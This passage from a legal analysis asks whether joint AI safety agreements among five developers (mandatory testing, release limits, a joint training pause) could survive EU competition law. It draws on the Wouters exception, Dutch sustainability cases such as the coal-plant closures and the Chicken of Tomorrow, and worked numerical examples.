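*Consiglio Nazionale dei Geologi* (*CNG*, 2013), an earlier case on professional fees, involved a rule that was too vague for the test. Italy had abolished compulsory minimum fees in 2006. Under the geologists' code of conduct, members still had to set fees that reflected the difficulty of the job, the knowledge and commitment it required, and the dignity of the profession. The Italian competition authority thought the professional body was using the code to steer its members back towards the old tariff.

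The Court asked the Italian judges to decide, in particular, whether the criterion of dignity was necessary to protect geologists' clients, and to consider how the professional body applied the code in practice. Difficulty and knowledge are related to the quality of a survey. Dignity is harder to connect with it, since a geologist who correctly warns a family about an unstable slope protects them equally well at a low price.

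After the January 2024 rulings on notaries and lawyers, a court might treat a similar fee rule as a restriction by object and not consider whether it was necessary.

AI developers could easily write a clause like the geologists'. If the Developers' Association told its members to release models "at a responsible pace", no court could judge whether the clause was necessary, because nobody could say what it required. A court would then have to infer its meaning from the Association's conduct. If the Association complained to a member that it had launched too soon after its last model, that would suggest the clause was about speed, and an opponent would compare the clause to the old tariff.

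### Can a rule work if outsiders ignore it?

The five developers cannot make other companies obey their rules. If criminals can switch to another company's model, holding back a member's model protects few people.

This does not make the rule inconsistent in the way FIFA's was. FIFA chose to exempt agents it could have bound, whereas the Association has no power over outsiders. A measure also does not have to solve the whole problem. The Court accepted that Scotland's minimum price was one part of a wider strategy against heavy drinking. But the developers must show how much protection remains when outsiders are not bound.

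Outsiders matter least to the testing rule, because a hospital choosing between two members' models benefits from their scores whatever other companies do. But the rule lets a developer release a model with a terrible score, so it protects the public only if customers, security teams or regulators act on the scores. The Court had a similar doubt in *Royal Antwerp* about the quota for home-grown players, which a rich club could meet by buying players trained by other clubs instead of training its own.

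The case for the release limit depends on what other models criminals can get. If developers outside the agreement are months behind, a delay gives hospitals time to repair their systems. If one of them already offers an equally capable model for download, the limit may achieve almost nothing. The parties could add a clause that suspends the limit in that case. In its April 2025 safety framework, OpenAI reserved a similar right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Safety advocates may dislike such a clause because it lets the least careful company set the standard, but without it the parties might be defending a restriction that no longer protects anyone.

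The release limit does not cover internal models, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so the developers should defend it only as a protection against misuse.

Developers outside the agreement limit how long the joint pause is useful. If the best outsider is six months behind the five developers and keeps training, it will catch up halfway through a twelve-month pause. For the remaining six months, the most capable model may belong to a company outside the agreement. Computing power is also an imperfect measure of danger, because a developer could make an existing model much better at breaking into networks through further training that stayed under the cap.

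Companies outside the pause help the developers at the last step, because customers can still buy from them. A pause that every company in the world joined would work best but would also restrict competition most. The developers therefore cannot argue both that outsiders are too far behind to undermine the pause and that those same outsiders provide strong competition.

### Would something milder do?

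The alternative to any agreement is for each developer to act alone. Any developer could take the Intrusion Test and publish its score, and the Association could make the test freely available so that the scores were comparable. The developers would have to answer that a company with a bad score would not publish it, and that bad scores are the ones people most need to know. This is convincing, but it supports only the duty to test and publish.

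The 30-day notice is harder to defend. As with FIFA's disclosure rule, necessity depends on who needs the information. Customers need a score that names the model, so anonymised figures would not be enough. But they do not need it a month before they can buy the model, and experts who check for danger in advance could receive it in confidence.

For the release limit, the developers would have to show that they would release dangerous models without it. OpenAI's decision to pause some of its training after the Hugging Face attack is evidence against this, but a company that pauses after an accident may still be reluctant to lose sales to prevent one. The best evidence would be internal documents showing that a developer brought a launch forward or cut a safety test short because a rival was about to release, though few companies would want to hand these over.

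Sharing test results is another alternative. A developer whose model finds weaknesses in hospital software could tell the hospitals and give security firms early access, so that they could repair the weaknesses before criminals had the model. The release limit would be unnecessary if this prevented as many break-ins, but it probably would not, because many organisations are slow to repair their systems. The developers could still combine sharing with the limit and end the delay sooner.

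Individual action is the weakest alternative to the joint pause, since one developer that stops training does not slow the others. A milder agreement would be much harder to rule out. The developers could agree to stop training only at the company whose model crossed the threshold, to stop only training that is likely to produce the same dangerous skill, or to confine models during tests without restricting training. To justify the pause, they would have to explain why none of these would be enough.

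The *Buist* plaintiffs prefer regulation, and an EU court would have to decide whether a possible future law counts as a milder measure. It probably should not, because the developers cannot pass a law, and a law that held back every dangerous model would also bind outsiders, so fewer models would reach the market. An existing law counts, as the rules on drivers' hours did in *API*, so the developers should make their agreement end automatically when legislation covers the same danger.

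### Scope and penalties

A necessary rule can still cover too much. The release limit applies to a whole model, although the danger may lie in one ability. If a developer can switch off the model's hacking ability and sell the model without it, the evaluator should be able to allow that.

The joint pause has a scope problem like the one with the agents' unpaid fees. Just as an agent lost money because of a later transfer he had no part in, four developers must stop because of a fifth company's model. The comparison is not exact, because developers use similar methods and one dangerous model may suggest that the others are dangerous too. But the four should be able to show that their own models are safe, and a rule that gives them no chance to do so looks arbitrary.

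Penalties must also be proportionate. In *CONI*, the case about the former Juventus directors, the Court said that a sports body's criteria for penalties must be transparent, objective and non-discriminatory, and must take account of the nature, duration and gravity of the breach. The Association could not impose the same penalty on a developer that released a model one day early by mistake and on one that concealed its score. If fines went to the other members, they would profit from finding a breach, so it would be better to put the fines towards independent safety research.

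### A worked example

In this invented example, five developers with 80 per cent of sales agree to hold back any model that fails a test. The hold lasts at most 60 days and ends earlier if the model passes. Independent assessors run the test, and a developer can appeal to a separate panel, which decides within ten days.

One member, with 15 per cent of sales, has a model that fails. If the model went on sale at once, criminals would use it to break into 20 more networks a day. They could break into half of those networks with an outsider's model, so the hold prevents only 10 break-ins a day. The member needs 45 days to make the model pass. Without the agreement, it would have released the model after 15 days anyway.

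The agreement therefore causes 30 days of delay, which prevent 300 break-ins. During the delay, customers can use the developer's older model or buy from the four other members and the outsiders. If all the criminals could switch to the outsider's model, the agreement would prevent no break-ins and so would not be suitable. It would also prevent none if the developer would have waited 45 days anyway, in which case it would be unnecessary.

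| One change to the agreement | Step it mainly affects | Effect on the developers' case |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum of 12 months instead of 60 days | Suitability and final balance | Better protection, but a longer wait for customers |
| Ends on a fixed date instead of on passing | Necessity | Much weaker |
| Rivals decide instead of independent assessors | Object, before the exception applies; otherwise necessity | Possibly fatal |
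| No appeal | Necessity and final balance | Weaker |

**Length.** The longer maximum makes no difference to this model, which passes after 45 days. But if another model needed 200 days, the 60-day maximum would let it go on sale 140 days too early. At 10 break-ins a day, that would cause 1,400 break-ins that the agreement could have prevented. A short limit is therefore not always safer in law, because a rule that releases a dangerous model on a set day may not be suitable. With the longer maximum, a court would have to weigh customers' wait of more than six months against the danger in the final balance. The developers could strengthen their case by requiring the assessors to confirm every 60 days that the model is still dangerous.

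If the hold always lasted 60 days, the model would stay off the market for 15 days after it had passed. Those days would prevent no break-ins, and a hold that ended when the model passed would protect the public equally well, so the fixed end date fails the necessity test. It also removes the developer's reason to finish its safeguards quickly. If the fixed hold lasted twelve months, the unnecessary part would grow to 320 days.

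Now suppose that the four other members decide whether the model has passed, and that each day of delay brings them 1 million euros in extra sales. Prolonging their doubts for ten more days would earn them another 10 million euros in sales. Independent assessors could do the same job without this conflict of interest, so the rivals' role is unnecessary. A court might not reach the question of necessity, because unchecked power over a competitor can be a restriction by object.

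Tests also make mistakes, and an appeal can shorten the delays they cause. Suppose the five developers submit 20 safe models a year and the test wrongly fails one in ten. Without an appeal, those two models each wait the full 60 days, for a total of 120 days of needless restriction. An appeal that takes ten days cuts the total to 20 without letting a dangerous model out, provided that the appeal panel is competent.

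The Association's own panel would not be enough. In *International Skating Union v European Commission* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a court able to refer questions to it must have the power to review whether arbitrators' awards comply with EU competition law. In *CONI* the Court added that people whom a sports body bans from their work must be able to get the ban annulled, and suspended while the case continues. The developers should apply the same principle to a hold. A judgment two years later is of little use to a company whose model was new for 60 days, so the agreement should leave members free to ask a national court for an urgent order.

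## What does the debate on sustainability agreements show?

Long before AI developers, other companies asked whether competitors may jointly restrict themselves for the public good. Most of them wanted to protect the environment or animals, and lawyers call their deals sustainability agreements. The Court of Justice has never ruled on whether the Wouters exception covers such agreements. But the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), the Dutch competition authority, assessed two of them using real figures, and the European Commission has since issued guidelines on sustainability agreements.

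### The coal plants

In September 2013 Dutch employers, unions, environmental groups and public authorities signed an Energy Agreement to make the country's energy supply cleaner. The agreement included a plan for four electricity companies to close five 1980s coal plants in 2016 and 2017. These plants made up about a tenth of Dutch generating capacity. The companies had worked out the plan in their trade association, Energie-Nederland, which asked ACM whether it was lawful.

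Within weeks, ACM found in its *Analyse van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt* that the plan probably restricted competition. Without the old plants, the country would have to switch on more expensive ones sooner, and wholesale electricity prices would rise by about 0.9 per cent. Energie-Nederland pointed out that the industry had too much capacity and poor profits, but this did not help its case, just as overcapacity had not helped the Irish beef processors. ACM did not consider the Wouters exception and went on to Article 101(3), where it weighed the cleaner air against the higher bills.

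| Average yearly effect, 2016 to 2021 | Amount | ACM's valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Less nitrogen oxide | 1,500 tonnes | About €14 million |
| Less sulphur dioxide | 2,000 tonnes | About €11 million |
| Less fine dust | 100 tonnes | About €4 million |
| Less carbon dioxide | 4.7 million tonnes | Nothing |
| Higher electricity costs | 0.9 per cent on the wholesale price | €75 million |

ACM counted no benefit from lower carbon emissions because the EU's emissions trading system caps total emissions and makes companies hold an allowance for every tonne. Other companies would use the closed plants' allowances, so the closures would only move the emissions elsewhere. That left benefits of about 30 million euros a year against costs of 75 million. Energie-Nederland replied that its members would invest in offshore wind only if the closures went ahead, but ACM counted only benefits that followed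 directly from the closures. It also refused to resolve uncertainty in the figures in the companies' favour, because they had to prove their case.

The analysis drew a lot of criticism, which Don, a member of ACM's board, answered in a newspaper. In *Private arrangement in Energy Agreement to withdraw production capacity from the market*, he explained that the strict conditions should stop producers from choosing a public interest for themselves and harming their customers in its name. ACM could not count benefits to people who did not buy the electricity. Weighing customers' losses against other people's gains "requires a political assessment", he wrote, which the government could make through legislation.

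The government did so the next year. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2014), announced that the closure plan would lapse. Instead, the law would require coal plants to be at least 38 per cent efficient from January 2016 and 40 per cent from July 2017. The oldest plants were about 37 per cent efficient. Delta, one of the four companies, refused to support the new rule, but the law would bind it anyway.

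The ministry had also looked for ways to rescue the agreement. It concluded that adding environmental benefits would not be enough, partly because the government had other measures available, so the companies could not show that they needed to restrict competition. Separate deals between the government and each company would probably fail too, because the companies had already agreed on the closures together. AI developers could run into the same problem if they agree on a danger threshold among themselves and then each promise a government that they will apply it.

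A court that reasoned like the ministry would treat a possible law as a less restrictive alternative to a joint pause. Developers could answer that the Dutch government had helped negotiate the Energy Agreement and was ready to legislate, whereas von der Leyen has offered to hold talks with AI companies.

### The Chicken of Tomorrow

In 2013 Dutch supermarkets, poultry farmers and meat processors also agreed on better conditions for chickens. Under their "Chicken of Tomorrow" plan, the birds would live for 45 days instead of 40, with 19 to a square metre instead of 21. Supermarkets would stop selling regular chicken, and in *Industry-wide arrangements for the so-called Chicken of Tomorrow restrict competition* ACM said this went too far. Supermarkets sold 95 per cent of the chicken meat that Dutch consumers bought, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Valuing Sustainability?*, so people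 who wanted the cheaper regular chicken would have had almost nowhere to buy it.

ACM assessed this plan under Article 101(3) too. It asked more than 1,600 consumers to choose between chicken with different prices and living conditions, and inferred from their choices that they would pay 82 cents more per kilo for the improvements. The improvements would cost 1.46 euros per kilo, so consumers would lose 64 cents per kilo. ACM announced in January 2015 that the plan did not qualify. It also doubted that the companies needed an agreement, because supermarkets were already selling better chicken without one.

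One objection in the blog post was that this better chicken was a niche product for people who worry less about prices, so a supermarket that replaced its cheapest chicken on its own could still lose many customers. Another was that ACM's method favours causes that consumers happen to know about. This would put AI safety rules at a serious disadvantage, because few people think about hospital networks when they pay for a chatbot.

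A few months later, NL Times' *Survey* (2015) reported that 65 per cent of Dutch people supported the agreements. An environmental group commissioned the survey, but its result is compatible with ACM's because a shopper may support a rule that makes everybody pay more and still buy the cheaper pack while it is available.

ACM's 2020 follow-up study, *Dutch supermarkets offer chicken meat that is more sustainable*, found that nearly all the chicken then on sale came from birds kept in better conditions than the plan required. The market share of meat with independent welfare labels had almost doubled between 2014 and 2018. ACM took this as evidence that competition alone can improve standards. The study cannot show how quickly standards would have improved under the agreement, but its findings make it much harder to argue that the agreement was necessary.

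### The argument for using the Wouters exception

In both cases, ACM compared what customers paid with what they gained, although the companies mainly wanted to help people other than their customers. Several lawyers think the Wouters exception would suit such agreements better.

Bellis (2023), in *The Undue Reliance on Article 101(3) TFEU*, makes this argument most directly. He says the Commission has turned Article 101(3) into a test of economic efficiency, which does not suit agreements with non-economic aims such as cutting carbon emissions. The Wouters exception recognises that some competition does not deserve protection, so he finds it "a more promising avenue" for benefits to society as a whole. He also calls Article 101(3) a dead letter because the Commission has not based any individual decision on it since 2004. That is an exaggeration, since national authorities still apply it,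 but ACM's two cases show how hard its conditions are to satisfy.

Monti and Mulder (2017) had already argued in *Escaping the clutches of EU competition law* that ACM and the Commission read the Court's case law too narrowly. They want competition law and free-movement law to treat private environmental initiatives more alike. A state may restrict trade to protect the environment, so if the Court did borrow the exception from free-movement law, companies should be able to rely on the same aim. Holmes argues more broadly, in *Climate Change, Sustainability and Competition Law*, that the law should be changed if necessary so that companies can act together against climate change. He calls climate change an existential threat, as many people also call advanced AI.

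Competition authorities have been reluctant to adopt the public-interest exception. ACM noted in its draft guidelines on sustainability that EU judgments supported the exception, according to Macfarlanes' *Environmental sustainability and competition law in Europe*. But ACM found the doctrine "still insufficiently clear", Wolters Kluwer reported. Alec Burnside of the law firm Dechert thought this was a missed opportunity. He wanted the Commission to say when the exception would protect, for example, an agreement on minimum wages in a supply chain.

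Ben Van Rompuy objected that ordinary companies are not regulators, and added that the costs and benefits of sustainability standards are hard to assess.

Accountability is a more serious problem. *Green Rules, Fragmented Fields* (Galli and Santoni, 2026) reports the argument that competition authorities and judges have neither the mandate nor the methods to judge long-term effects on society. A greener product may also cost more than poorer customers can afford, and elected politicians are better placed to decide whether that is fair. Don's point about producers who decide for themselves what the public interest is applies even more strongly to the exception than to Article 101(3), because the exception does not require companies to compensate their customers. The coal companies had the support of unions, environmental groups and the government, which five AI developers who agreed on a release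 limit by themselves would lack.

Opponents can also argue that companies would rarely use Article 101(3) if an easier route were open to all. This objection weakened somewhat in December 2023, when the Court ruled that the exception cannot apply to restrictions by object. Bellis's article, published that month, does not discuss the change.

### The route the Commission chose

The European Commission revised its guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2023 and added a chapter on sustainability agreements. In the Commission's view, an agreement that restricts competition cannot escape Article 101(1) "simply by referring to a sustainability objective". In a footnote, the Commission acknowledges the Wouters exception and cites *Wouters* and *Meca-Medina*.

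The law firm Luther concludes that the Commission considers this case law inapplicable to sustainability. According to Wolters Kluwer, Van Rompuy thinks the Commission played the exception down without dismissing it. His reading fits the text better, because the Wouters test also requires more than a reference to an objective.

The Commission offered companies a "soft safe harbour" instead. A common sustainability standard is unlikely to have appreciable negative effects on competition if it meets six conditions. Companies must develop it openly, leave outsiders free to ignore it, let members go beyond it, share no more sensitive information than necessary and give latecomers access to it. In addition, either the standard must not significantly raise prices or lower quality, or the companies' combined market share must not exceed 20 per cent. Agreements to limit output do not qualify, so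 the safe harbour would not cover the release limit or the joint pause.

The testing rule could meet these conditions if the evaluator's fees did not push up prices much. It is less clear whether the rule would count as a sustainability standard. The Commission's definition is broad and includes human rights and "fostering resilient infrastructure", so developers could argue that protecting hospital networks falls within it. That argument is untested, and the Commission was plainly not thinking of AI. Developers would do better to use the conditions as a checklist than to rely on the safe harbour.

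Agreements outside the safe harbour may need an exemption under Article 101(3), where the Commission counts benefits to society only to a limited extent. Drivers who buy cleaner fuel breathe the cleaner air, so their share of that benefit counts. Europeans who buy sustainable cotton shirts do not live near the cotton fields, so cleaner water there counts only as far as they are willing to pay for it. Gassler (2023), in *The New Sustainability Chapter in the Horizontal Guidelines*, notes that the Commission kept this approach although critics had asked for a more generous one.

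Bellis complains that companies must put a figure on these benefits, but where no data exist, the Commission accepts other evidence of a clear positive effect on consumers in the market. It particularly values reports by public authorities and recognised academic organisations.

The EU legislature has given farmers a much easier route. Article 210a of the regulation on agricultural markets excludes certain sustainability agreements from Article 101 without requiring a fair share for consumers. Galli and Santoni report that in July 2025 the Commission approved an agreement under Article 210a that lets wine producers in southern France set indicative prices for organic and other environmentally certified wine. Competitors who coordinate prices normally have little chance under Article 101. If the legislature wanted AI developers to agree on release limits, a similar clause would help them far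 more than new guidelines.

### The first guidance letters

The Commission published its first two informal guidance letters under the 2022 notice on 9 July 2025, according to Mondaq.

One was about companies that run container terminals in European ports. They wanted to buy battery-electric vehicles together and agree on technical specifications, because electric vehicles cost more than diesel ones and different suppliers' chargers did not work together. The Commission had no concerns, provided that each company could still buy on its own, the joint purchases stayed below a cap and the companies exchanged only the sensitive information they needed.

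Under the other plan, car companies would negotiate together for licences to patents that technical standards require. They had less than 15 per cent of the licensing market. Their share of the market for the finished product was larger, but licences are a small part of its cost. Other companies could join, and patent holders could refuse to negotiate with the group. The Commission approved this plan as well.

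Neither group needed a public-interest defence, since the Commission was satisfied that each agreement left enough competition. The five AI developers would have a harder case, because they make most of the sales in the EU and the release limit takes away a member's freedom to sell a product. They can therefore find useful safeguards in the letters, but cannot learn from them how the Commission would treat a real restriction.

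Each letter took about six or seven months. If Amodei had written to the Commission on the day he published his essay, he could have expected an answer between mid-March and mid-April 2027. The planned Standards Authority might have been operating for months by then. The Commission answered medicine makers much faster during the pandemic, and it might do the same for AI, but only if it accepted that the danger was immediate.

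### How AI safety compares

| | Sustainability agreements | AI safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | The public, often including customers | Possible victims of an attack, some of them customers |
| Measuring the harm | Standard prices per kilo of pollution, consumer surveys | Counts of break-ins, but no standard price for one |
| Urgency | Usually years or decades | Often months |
| Number of companies | From four power companies to a whole retail sector | Five developers |
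| Reach | Local air, a European carbon market, farms abroad | Models and victims almost anywhere |
| Guidelines | A chapter and a safe harbour | None |

The benefits of AI safety rules fall even further outside the market than those of the coal closures. Suppose that each year the release limit costs the developers' customers 20 million euros in delayed models and prevents 100 million euros of damage from break-ins, 10 million of which the customers would have suffered. Society gains 80 million euros, but the customers are 10 million worse off, so the limit fails under Article 101(3). Under the Wouters exception, a court could weigh the whole 100 million against the harm to competition.

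Measuring the benefit would be harder than it was for the coal plants. ACM could value a kilo of nitrogen oxide at 9.40 euros because economists had worked out what it costs to prevent that emission by other means. Developers could copy this method by estimating what hospitals would have to spend on security to stop the same break-ins. If that sum were small, however, they would have shown that a cheaper alternative to their rule exists. No comparable method exists for valuing the risk that a future model escapes human control.

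The developers have a stronger urgency argument than the Dutch companies had. The Commission gives less weight to benefits that arrive late, and a release limit protects people from its first day. Legislation is also slow. More than two years passed between ACM's analysis of the coal plants and the planned start of the efficiency rule, and several generations of AI models could be released in that time. A court might still suspect developers of citing urgency to avoid scrutiny.

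The small number of developers makes an agreement both more effective and more dangerous to competition. The Commission gives the example of ten washing machine makers, two of which agree to drop their more polluting models. Customers would buy polluting models from the other eight. Five developers with most of the market could avoid that problem, but they could also coordinate on prices more easily than a large industry could.

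The worldwide market weakens the case under Article 101(3), because benefits to a hospital in Brazil would count for as little as benefits to the cotton fields. The public-interest exception may be more generous, since the IOC's anti-doping rules protected athletes from every country and the Court did not consider only Europeans. However, criminals who move to an outsider's model would cancel out part of the release limit's benefit, as other companies' emissions would have cancelled out the carbon savings.

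The Commission has no equivalent guidelines for AI developers, but some of its reasoning on sustainability could apply to them. It accepts that companies may need an agreement to reach a substantially higher standard than the law requires, which would support safety rules that go beyond the AI Act. It also treats agreements as outside Article 101 if they only ensure compliance with precise requirements in binding international treaties, such as bans on child labour, that a state has not fully enforced. Agreements to comply with a treaty that set a danger threshold for AI models could be treated the same way, but no such treaty exists.

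### Do *ROGON* and *Tondela* reopen the argument?

*ROGON* and *Tondela* weaken the objection that ordinary companies are not regulators, because the Court extended the exception to private bodies without state powers and to informal coordination between an association and its members. The coal companies' plan would fit the second category, because they made it within their association, Energie-Nederland. It is less certain that the Chicken of Tomorrow would qualify, because the supermarkets, farmers and processors that made it do not belong to one profession or sector body.

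The coal companies would probably still lose, because their agreement to remove a tenth of the country's capacity resembles the Irish beef plan. A court would probably find a restriction by object and refuse to apply the exception. Under *Tondela*, the aim of cleaner air would not decide that question.

*Tondela* may even have made the law stricter than the Commission's 2023 guidelines. Under the guidelines, authorities must examine an agreement's effects if the parties show that its main object is sustainability and this casts reasonable doubt on whether it is harmful by nature. The Commission relied by analogy on *Generics (UK)*, but the benefits in that case concerned competition itself. A sustainability aim can still help at this stage if customers regard the greener product as better.

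The judgments therefore help most with agreements that are too restrictive for the safe harbour but are not restrictions by object. The chicken plan might have been one of these, and the release limit probably is. Developers would have a stronger argument on necessity than the supermarkets did. Shoppers who care about chickens can buy higher-welfare meat, but a hospital that chooses a safer model is still exposed to criminals using a dangerous one. An opponent would still cite ACM's 2020 study and ask whether the developers would have become safer anyway by competing.
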